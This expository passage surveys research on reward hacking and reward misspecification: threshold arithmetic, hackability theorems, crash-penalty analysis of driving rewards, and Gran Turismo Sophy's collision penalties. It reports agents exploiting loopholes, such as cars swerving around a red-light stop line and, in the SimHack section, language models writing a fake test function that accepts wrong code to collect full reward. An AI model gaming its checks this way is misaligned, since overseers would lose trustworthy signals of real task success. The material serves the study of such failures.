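The brisk policy has the highest true value. It scores higher than the patient policy when 7 − 3w exceeds 4 − w, which means the weight w is below 1.5, and higher than the pushy policy when 7 − 3w exceeds 9 − 8w, which means w is above 0.4. A fully trained agent therefore chooses correctly when the weight is between 0.4 and 1.5, and halving the correct weight doesn't lower the true value. At 0.39 the agent switches to the pushy policy and the true value drops from 4 to 1. It stays at 1 if the weight is reduced further, even to zero.

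The size of the drop also follows from the formula. At the threshold, the two policies have equal proxy value, so the loss in true value is the error in the weight multiplied by the difference in hard stops: (1 − 0.4) × (8 − 3) = 3. A small error can therefore cause a large loss if the policies on either side of a threshold behave very differently. This makes small rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly dangerous, since policies can differ enormously in how often they collect them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* represents the achievable averages as a shape with corners, where a slight tilt of the reward can move the best policy from one corner to a distant one.

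The same example can produce a phase transition without any change to the reward. Suppose the weight is 0.3 and a small network can learn only the patient and brisk policies. It will learn the brisk one, which has a proxy value of 6.1 and a true value of 4. A larger network that can also learn the pushy policy will do so, because that policy scores half a point higher on the proxy, although it scores three points lower on the true objective. With a weight of 0.5, the larger network would still learn the brisk policy.

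This arithmetic may explain why most of the misweightings in Pan and colleagues' table did no harm. They tried one wrong weight in each case, and it may have fallen on the safe side of a threshold. This is a conjecture, because they did not map the thresholds. The jumps also depend on the agent having only a few distinct policies to choose from. If it can adjust its behaviour continuously, for example by flying a little less smoothly, the true reward can decline gradually instead.

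### Correlation and the search for warning signs

The correlation between a proxy and the true reward is only a partial guide to whether reward hacking will occur. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 simulated runs of a policy, once very early in training and once when the proxy reward was at its highest. It was lower in the trained agents but still high. It was negative in only one of the four tasks they examined, the ramp with average speed as the reward. Reward hacking was worst in that task, and the most strongly correlated pairs of proxy and true reward showed none. But hacking also occurred where the correlation was clearly positive. This can happen because the correlation shows whether one policy's better runs by the proxy are also better by the true reward, while training selects among different policies.

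Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave each detector a *trusted policy*, one that people had checked and found acceptable, though not excellent. The detector ran the unknown policy and compared its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situations. A large distance between them counted as a sign that the unknown policy was bad.

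The researchers scored the detectors by how often they ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives results for one measure, the Hellinger distance, which the detectors summarised by either its average over the run or its range.

| Faulty reward | Policies tested (problematic) | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
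| Ramp, misweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Ramp, narrow scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Ramp, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing road, misweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector worked well in every case. A third detector, which averaged a different distance, scored only 45.2% on the epidemic policies. The samples are also tiny. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to rank, so the difference between 81.0% and 76.2% in the first row is a single pair. One of the researchers labeled the policies by comparing their true rewards.

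The average may also be misleading in the epidemic row. A policy that acts like the trusted one on most days but very differently on a few critical days has a small average distance from it and a large range. Pan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, returned to three of these tasks and used a trusted policy during training as well. This "base policy" imitates a human driver in the traffic task. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective in the behaviour they are used to seeing. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so among them a higher average speed does mean shorter commutes. Training on speed alone takes the agent into situations where this correlation no longer holds.

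They define reward hacking as cases where the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. All three tasks fitted this definition. In the traffic task, the base policy scored −2,280 on the true objective, and training on speed alone reduced this to −57,380.

To remedy this, they subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the agent departs from the base policy, with a lighter penalty if the correlation is strong. The traffic score then improved to −1,150, better than the base policy and fairly close to the −930 of an agent trained directly on the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the best penalty raised the score only from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

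The penalty's effect depended heavily on what it compared. Penalising unusual actions, the kind of difference Pan and colleagues' detectors looked for, did not really improve on the base policy in the epidemic or glucose tasks. In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues had reversed the roles, so that health was the true objective and the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked much like the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual *situations* discouraged this drift and raised the true score from −72,600 to −47,600.

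These results use the best penalty strength in each case, and finding it requires the true reward, which designers are assumed not to have. The theory suggests a strength, but it depends on the correlation between the two rewards, which designers would also have to estimate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the proxy itself. It adopts a version of the same definition and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for its repaired reward does no worse on the true objective than the reference policy.

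### Leaving a consideration out

When a reward omits a consideration entirely, rather than weighting it slightly wrong, nothing in the reward restrains the agent from sacrificing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied when this leads to disaster. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy reward includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent the agent from increasing all of them forever.

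Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. In a made-up starting state, revenue and engagement are 2 each, and diversity and well-being are 6 each.

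The true utility starts at 16 and the proxy at 4. The agent may first move to 5 for every attribute, which raises the utility to 20 and the proxy to 10. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement take all the available attention, at about 7.07 each, leaving diversity and well-being at zero. At that point the proxy has risen to 14.1, while the true utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value.

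Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two main conditions, true utility eventually falls without bound if the agent pushes the proxy to its limit. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when raising each attribute brings diminishing returns but never takes fewer resources. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough to cause such a loss. In the recommender example, the loss stops at 14.1 because the agent gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero.

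The model also assumes that the agent will eventually have to give up attributes missing from the proxy to gain more of those in it. The pacifist plane in Riverraid faced no such trade-off. Its reward left out the game score, but surviving longer also raised the score.

The theorem concerns one fixed proxy that the agent optimises without limit, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid its result. If the agent can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, gains on a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. This is difficult in practice, since it means protecting things nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. The guarantee then holds only if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond.

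### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. This is a stronger requirement than a good final policy, since a single pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders makes the proxy hackable.

The traffic example with w = 0.5 is hackable by this definition, even though the policy with the highest proxy reward is also the best by true value. The proxy gives the pushy policy 5.0 and the patient one 3.5, while their true values are 1 and 3. An agent that learned to be patient, then pushy, then brisk would get worse before it got better, and it would stay worse if training stopped at the pushy stage.

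Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that if the agent may choose any randomised policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This again follows from the dot product. They calculate a policy's value by multiplying the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted, and adding the results. When small adjustments to the policy are possible in every direction, two rewards that differ in more than scale will disagree about some adjustments, and one of these raises the proxy while lowering the true value. The problem remains even if only policies that are nearly the best under the proxy are considered.

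The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. If the list of policies is also finite, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen creates ties but never reverses the true ranking of two options. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though the other two are worth more together.

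Ignoring differences in value can be safe or unsafe, depending on how large they are. If the three rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the third room, the kitchen, is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning the other two combined, but the proxy still gives a higher score for cleaning the other two.

Skalse and colleagues also claimed that any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently allows some unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this fails when the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line, as they always do with only two policies. If the true reward ranks A above B, a proxy can rank them the same way, reverse them or tie them, and a tie makes it useless as a reward. With three policies whose visit counts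 don't lie on one line, a proxy can tie two of them and still rank the third above or below them.

The same paper extends the idea to errors in the simulator. Even with a perfect reward, policy A can score higher than policy B in an inaccurate simulation but lower in reality. When an agent can vary its policy freely, such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the simulation and reality rank all policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies protects less against simulator errors than against a faulty reward, because there may be no inaccurate simulator that ranks some policies above others without reversing any true ranking. However, the paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before small errors in the simulator cause reversals beyond a chosen size.

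These results show that a bad step exists, but not how likely training is to take it. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward might rank a policy that solves climate change below one that washes the dishes, but no training run will find the climate policy.

### Predicting when an exploit will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when training will find a known exploit, using language models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning. The models earned 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing either the real tests or a weaker check. In the main experiments, the instructions mentioned a testing function without showing it, so a model could write its own version that accepted wrong answers and collect the full reward.

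Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit the loophole. Models that cheated more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the size of the training updates all changed the onset, and repeating the same set-up gave different results.

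For each programming problem, their simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, exploit the loophole, or do neither. At each step it draws some attempts at random, without running the language model, and adjusts the probabilities. The adjustments account for how a rewarded exploit on one problem affects behaviour on the others, as estimated from real training runs. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of likely onsets.

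The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset in eight training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. They used some sample attempts from the larger model, but no data from its training. The predictions were wrong by 11.3% on average. When they instead used five real runs of each set-up to predict the median of five others, the error was 23.5%, because individual runs vary so much.

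One set-up lowers the average error of both methods, because each has an error of exactly zero there. Presumably no run reached the threshold, and the final step then counts as the onset. Without that set-up, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. Its advantage also nearly disappears for early onsets, which matter most to anyone deciding how long it is safe to train. Predictions of the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, scored 0.079 for SimHack and 0.083 for the real runs (lower is better).

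The method takes little enough computing time that researchers can compare many options. The ten small runs took about 133 A100 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four new orderings of the problems and tested them in real training. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and the share of correct, honest solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

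The common practice of starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that when the hard problems arrive together at the end, honest solutions become too rare to compete much with the exploit. More attempts per problem also tended to speed up hacking, because the extra exploration made the model more likely to find a rare loophole. In Jueng's grid, by contrast, too little exploration kept the agent from finding the goal.

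SimHack works only if the exploit is known in advance, because it needs earlier runs on the same set of problems in which models used the loophole, and a reliable way to label the cheating. Pan and colleagues could not have used it to foresee the car stopping on the ramp if no smaller agent had ever stopped there. The better orderings also left the loophole open and only gave the model more time to learn honest solutions before cheating took over.

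## Driving agents and the price of a crash

Pan and colleagues made their rewards faulty on purpose. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues instead looked for faults in rewards that other researchers had meant to work. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten closely. The close examination required a lot of correspondence, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

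Most of these rewards are sums. The car earns points for speed or progress and loses points for collisions, so the designer has to decide how much progress offsets a crash. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for such rewards. Some of the checks don't require a trained agent, so a fault they find in the reward can't be mistaken for a fault in the training.

### When crashing earns more than staying parked

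One check compares the returns of two trips whose ranking people would agree on. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions (collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task), and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

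The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contains one of the seven. Its reward pays 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It deducts 2 points if the car moves fully into the opposite lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate the returns on a one-kilometre route as

$$\text{crash halfway: } 500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501 \qquad \text{parked: } 0 \qquad \text{completed: } 1003$$

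The damage term is far too small to matter. Crashing is discouraged here because a collision ends the episode, so the car loses the points for the remaining 500 metres. That loss makes crashing worse than finishing the trip, but it doesn't make crashing worse than staying parked, because a parked car never earns those points either.

A bigger penalty doesn't help if the other terms outweigh it. Another of the seven rewards deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car regains the 100 points in less than a fifth of a second.

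One of the seven comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues accept that real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

### How much risk a reward allows

A reward function can score a guaranteed crash below staying parked and still favour very dangerous driving. Knox and colleagues measure this with the *indifference point*, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

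Suppose a completed trip earns g, a crash costs c and staying parked earns 0. If the car crashes with probability q, the expected return from driving is (1 − q)g − qc. This is above zero when

$$q < \frac{g}{g + c}$$

With g = 10 and c = 100, the limit is 10/110, or about 9%. An agent that crashes on one trip in twelve therefore still does better by driving than by staying parked, even though the penalty for a crash is ten times the value of a trip.

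Human drivers crash far less often. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites about one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and one per 24,800 km in the harder traffic of San Francisco. If each trip is 10 km long, the US rate is one crash in 80,000 trips. Setting the indifference point at that rate would require a penalty of about 800,000 points instead of 100. Setting it at the San Francisco rate would still require about 25,000.

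If staying parked earns something other than zero, the limit becomes

$$q^* = \frac{G_{\text{completed}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{completed}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

where each G is the return from that outcome. The strictest of the nine rewards belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It deducts small amounts for time and acceleration, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a crash at v metres per second. A completed trip returns −31.4, waiting until time runs out returns −120, and a crash halfway returns about −2,342. The limit is therefore 88.6/2,310.5, or 3.8% of trips. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash, but their published result follows only from the larger figure.)

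At the 3.8% limit, a car completes about 25 trips for every crash. The trips are only 40 metres long, so the reward is higher for driving than for parking even if the car crashes once per kilometre. The other reward that gave parking a higher score than a crash was written for crossing intersections, and its limit is one crash every 110 metres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The LeTS-Drive reward would favour driving even at about 2,000 times that crash rate. The comparison is rough, partly because police reports miss minor bumps that a simulator counts, but the missed bumps are unlikely to account for a gap this large.

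An indifference point does not predict how often a trained agent will crash, because even with g = 10 and c = 100 the agent gains 1.1 points for every percentage point it cuts from its crash rate. The low penalty does harm when driving more safely means giving up other reward. Suppose the car can save time worth 1 point by pulling out into a smaller gap, which adds half a percentage point to its crash risk. The added risk lowers its expected reward by 0.005 × 110, or 0.55 points, so a well-trained agent will pull out. With a penalty of 800,000, the same risk would lower expected reward by about 4,000 points and the agent would wait.

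### The car that learns not to move

Designers have a reason to avoid a penalty of 800,000, because an untrained agent crashes constantly and a large penalty can make it stop driving before it learns to drive well. Rearranging the formula gives the largest penalty at which driving is still worthwhile, if a completed trip again earns 10 points.

| How often the agent currently crashes | Largest penalty at which driving beats parking |
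|---|---|
| 1 trip in 2 | 10 |
| 1 trip in 5 | 40 |
| 1 trip in 100 | 990 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 9,990 |
| 1 trip in 80,000 | about 800,000 |

With a crash penalty of 800,000 points, an agent that crashes on one trip in five loses an average of 160,000 points per trip. It can avoid this loss by staying still, but then it gets no more driving practice. The reward may be right and the agent undertrained, like Jueng's agent, which kept falling into the pit before it could find the goal.

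In other cases, parking is the best policy under the reward. *DriveMind* (2025), which presents a driving method based on vision-language models, compares it with several older hand-written rewards. One of these deducts 1 point for a collision and gives no points for anything else. Agents trained on it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, ended up driving at close to zero speed. No policy can score higher than a parked car under this reward, so longer training would not have helped. A second reward also gave points for progress, with a weight of 1 against 5 for collisions, but it too often produced overly cautious driving.

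### Why designers add hints

Much of the value of a drive depends on how it ends, so designers add shaping rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, and arguably in two more. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight, overtake, or avoid changing lanes.

These hints can be wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In the racing game, the researchers reported that their cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

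Eight of the closely examined papers used reward shaping. None separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee, as potential-based shaping does, that it left the best policy unchanged. Only three of the eight reported their agents' returns. Without the returns, readers can't easily tell whether an agent crashed because it had learned poorly how to maximize the reward or because the reward penalized crashes too lightly.

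Knox and colleagues also answer the argument that an agent still learning to drive needs a low crash penalty. They argue that the true reward defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the current agent drives. Designers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or they could start with a small crash penalty and raise it as the agent improves, moving down the table above until the penalty reaches its true value. The finished agent would then have trained on the right reward. Knox and colleagues propose this schedule but do not test it.

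*CORAL* (2026) changes its reward weights as training moves to harder stages. Its bonus for reaching the goal also grows at each stage, by 40% of its original size. A larger bonus alone would make the agent more willing to risk a crash, so the crash penalty has to grow faster than the bonus for the agent to become more careful.

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the weights and repeated the process. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used during tuning. Pan and colleagues' longer Riverraid runs showed that a reward that looks fine early in training can fail later.

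### What the rewards leave out

Knox and colleagues also check rewards for missing considerations, listing eight that matter in driving, including fuel use, obedience to the law and passengers' experience. They treat an omission as a warning and do not count how many rewards fail this check. The intersection reward, for example, covers only time, collisions and arrival, so the agent loses no reward for braking harshly.

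Any consideration added to the reward needs a good measure. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average score as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, even though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second.

One proposal is to express every outcome in money, so the designer doesn't have to invent weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. By the indifference formula, a trip worth $10 would justify at most a 1 in 1.16 million chance of killing someone, before counting any other cost.

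Published rewards still vary widely in how they penalize a crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those terms alone, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist on fewer than 62.5% of trips. But the paper's method is meant to control risk, so the reward may not be the agent's only restraint. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second windows and replaces the whole window's return with −5 if the car crashes, so progress earlier in the window can't make up for the collision.

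### One driver trained at many prices

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did not fix a single set of reward weights before training. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users in each simulated world, and one neural network controls them all. The network learns by self-play, without recordings of human drivers. The reward still includes shaping, because it covers reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying centred and aligned in the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly.

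Each agent receives its own random weights and can observe them, but it can't observe anyone else's. If w is the set of weights, π_w the policy the network follows when given w, and f(π_w) that policy's average totals for each consideration, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\,w \cdot f(\pi_w)\,\right]$$

which is the expected return averaged over the random choice of weights. One network thus learns a whole range of driving styles. Some agents are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Researchers can choose a style after training by changing the weights they feed into the network. The random weights also improve coverage, because careful drivers get practice with reckless ones.

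The designers still have to decide which reward weights to use on the road. For their main reliability test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose weights that put safety first for every vehicle. The agents averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, compared with 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The researchers make no claim about physical roads. All the other simulated cars were driven by copies of the same cautious agent, and the random disturbances were milder than in training.

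Most driving is uneventful and teaches the network little, so the researchers discarded up to 80% of the training samples and kept those in which the chosen action made a noticeable difference. As the agents made fewer real mistakes, simulator bugs began to account for most of the remaining crashes and departures from the road. Some cars had "left the road" because rounding errors in the maps created gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes. The researchers found these bugs by watching videos of the failures.

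The researchers also analysed every collision in two outside benchmarks. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they judged none of them to be its fault. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they considered five of them avoidable and at least partly its fault. Counting only those five lowers the Waymax collision rate from 0.42% to 0.01%. The researchers were judging their own system, though they published videos of all the reported infractions.

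The benchmarks also set different penalties. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score does not account for red lights at all.

### Faults that a higher weight cannot fix

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller networks in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a real car. An agent earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. It loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points for a crash at v metres per second, where C is a random weight between 0 and 1. For testing, the researchers set C and the other reward weights to their maximum.

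Even the maximum crash penalty is small. Ignoring discounting and the small rewards for lane position and smoothness, a car that completes a 40-second drive at 10 metres per second with eight waypoints earns 2 points. If it crashes halfway, it earns 1 point and loses 2, for a total of −1. Driving therefore scores better on average than staying parked unless the car crashes on more than two-thirds of its trips, which is a weaker requirement than LeTS-Drive's. Yet across three CARLA benchmarks, the better of the two networks had only 15 collisions with other vehicles, several of which the other vehicles caused, and one with a pedestrian. It also hit fixed objects such as light poles, which the researchers had left out of its observations. An agent usually gives up very little reward to avoid a crash, so a low penalty can be enough in ordinary traffic.

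The random weights also let Sisask and colleagues see at which values the penalties affected driving. Agents with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but above a weight of 0.25 the rate stayed about the same. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1, although random weights should put such a driver in only about 19% of pairs. The other driver's weight made little difference, probably because one careful driver has a limited ability to prevent a crash.

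At red lights, the agents found a loophole. The simulator penalises a car for crossing a stop line while the light is red, but the line covers only the lane that enters the intersection. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and paid nothing. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this trick. The rest came mainly from a difference between their definition of a violation and CARLA's. The penalty has narrow scope, and raising its weight would only make the detour more attractive. (Gigaflow's agents ran very few red lights under what appears to be a similar rule, and Sisask and colleagues can't explain why.)

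Sisask and colleagues included no penalty for crossing a stop line in their reward, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. They sent pairs of cars towards 63 junctions where one car faced a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. The agents had learned to avoid each other without learning who had priority, which works among copies of one network but could be dangerous among people who expect others to stop.

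In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested how well such policies drive in unfamiliar traffic. They compared a self-play policy with PDM, a planner that follows hand-written rules, on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes and 1,000 chosen for difficult interactions, with scores out of 100.

| Scenes and surrounding traffic | PDM | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes, rule-based traffic | 63.7 | 58.8 |
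| Interactive scenes, rule-based traffic | 24.0 | 46.7 |
| Interactive scenes, self-play traffic | 29.1 | 59.5 |
| Interactive scenes, recorded human traffic | 20.6 | 38.8 |

In rule-based traffic, a tester who used only the random scenes would have chosen PDM, which does about half as well as the self-play policy in difficult interactions. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the traffic they train with, but these scores alone are weak evidence for that. When recorded human traffic replaces self-play traffic, the self-play policy's score falls by 35%, but the score of PDM, which never trained with either, also falls by 29%. Recorded cars may be harder for any planner to deal with because they can't react to the car under test.

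The benchmark scores a scene as zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so crashing scores the same as staying parked. With c = 0 in the formula, the indifference point is a crash rate of 100%, and driving scores higher than parking at any lower rate.

Other researchers use human driving to supply what the reward leaves out. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards self-play agents for resembling a model of human drivers, because agents that only maximise a reward may behave in ways people can't anticipate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human data. Sisask and colleagues suggest the same approach for stop lines, since they have not yet found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way.

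## A racing agent that had to learn sportsmanship

A few years before Sisask and colleagues struggled to define giving way, a team at Sony AI had a similar problem in a racing game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, which plays the realistic PlayStation 4 game Gran Turismo Sport. The agent had to beat some of the world's best players without driving so roughly that the judges would disqualify it.

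The agent sets the steering and either the throttle or the brake ten times a second. It receives a map of roughly the next six seconds of track and the exact position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars. The team trained it to race a different car on each of three tracks: Dragon Trail Seaside, Lago Maggiore, and the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans course, where the cars can exceed 300 km/h.

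### Fast laps and the reward for passing

The agent first learned to drive fast. Its reward was for progress around the track, with penalties for leaving it, hitting walls or losing grip. Within a day or two, it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set, and after more than a week of further training its lap times stopped improving. In July 2021, three top drivers each tried to beat its time on a different track and lost by 1.5, 0.2 and 1.8 seconds.

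Those laps took place on an empty track. The agent learned to follow a fairly fast opponent, because it could collect nearly all the progress reward that way without risking a crash. The team therefore added a reward for every metre the agent gained on a nearby car and an equal penalty for every metre it lost. Moving from 10 metres behind a car to 5 metres ahead earns 15 points before weighting, and dropping back to 10 metres behind loses 15, so the agent can't accumulate this reward by passing the same car repeatedly.

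This resembles potential-based shaping, but one difference matters. If Φ is the agent's lead in metres (negative when it is behind), the passing reward for one step is

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The bracket is the standard shaping term, which never changes the best policy. The last term is a small reward for being ahead, about 1% of the lead at each step, since γ was 0.9896. Exact shaping could not have helped if following really was the best policy under the progress reward, whereas this version gives the agent a reason to be in front. (It applies only to cars up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind.)

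The full reward is a weighted sum, with weights that the team tuned by hand for each track.

| Term | How it works | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | metres advanced along the centre line, not counted while off course | driving fast |
| Off-course penalty | time off course multiplied by speed squared, or by speed alone at Sarthe | preventing shortcuts across corners |
| Wall penalty | time touching a wall multiplied by speed squared | avoiding walls |
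| Tyre-slip penalty | grows as tyres slide away from the direction they point; not used at Sarthe | keeping control |
| Passing reward | metres gained or lost on nearby cars | overtaking and defending |
| Any-collision penalty | fixed amount for any contact, whoever caused it | discouraging contact |
| Rear-end penalty | squared difference in velocity when hitting a car in front | preventing a common cause of spins |
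| Unsporting-collision penalty | extra fixed amount for contact that is probably the agent's fault; Sarthe only | deterring bad driving without making the agent timid |

### Who caused the collision?

Light contact is normal in racing. Officials called stewards decide which incidents deserve a penalty based on context, including how the contact affected each car's race. The game's data on contact showed the agent only that two cars had touched. Even people who know the game often disagree about good driving. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten of them which of two agents better met the goal of winning while racing fairly, and they agreed with one another 79% of the time.

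Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the team's attempts to write a suitable penalty for collisions. At first they penalised every collision equally. The agent sometimes braked near other cars or let them through, partly because it lost points for collisions its opponents caused. With a very large penalty, it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone, much like the parked cars in the previous section.

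The team then tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without a penalty. Just over a week before the first public event, the agents rammed and blocked expert players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The players warned that stewards would disqualify the agents from a real event.

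The solution combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for clear misconduct. To see why this can work, suppose a pass is worth 8 points and staying behind is worth 0. A fair attempt leads to contact 20% of the time, but the agent is at fault in only 5% of attempts. The agent could also shove the other car aside in a way the blame rule doesn't recognise.

| Collision penalty | Fair attempt | Shove that the rule misses |
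|---|---|---|
| 60 for any contact | −4 | −52 |
| 60 only when the rule blames the agent | 5 | 8 |
| 10 for any contact, plus 50 when the rule blames the agent | 3.5 | −2 |

The first penalty makes the agent timid, and the second makes it reckless. Under the third, the fair attempt is the best choice. The weights still have to be right, since a small change in one can change which policy is best. If the penalty for any contact were 5 instead of 10, the shove would be worth 3 points and would again beat staying behind.

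### Practising what hardly ever happens

Self-play works well for Go and chess, but it gave the agent poor practice for racing people. A human may brake slightly earlier for a corner than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself will run into the back of the human's car and receive the penalty. Wurman and colleagues point out that in Go, one player's poor move doesn't earn the other player a penalty.

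They therefore trained the agent against a mixture of the game's built-in drivers and agents from earlier experiments. The choice of opponents greatly affected how it drove around other cars. Agents that trained only against the built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later raced Gran Turismo Sophy. Agents that trained against aggressive opponents avoided other cars and were uncompetitive, which Sony AI compares to learned helplessness. All these agents had the same reward, so a tester who saw only the final driving could easily have blamed the collision weights instead of the opponents.

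Some skills also depend on what an opponent does. To make a slingshot pass, a driver follows closely behind another car on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then uses the extra speed to pull out and overtake. The chance may come a few times in a race or not at all. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left.

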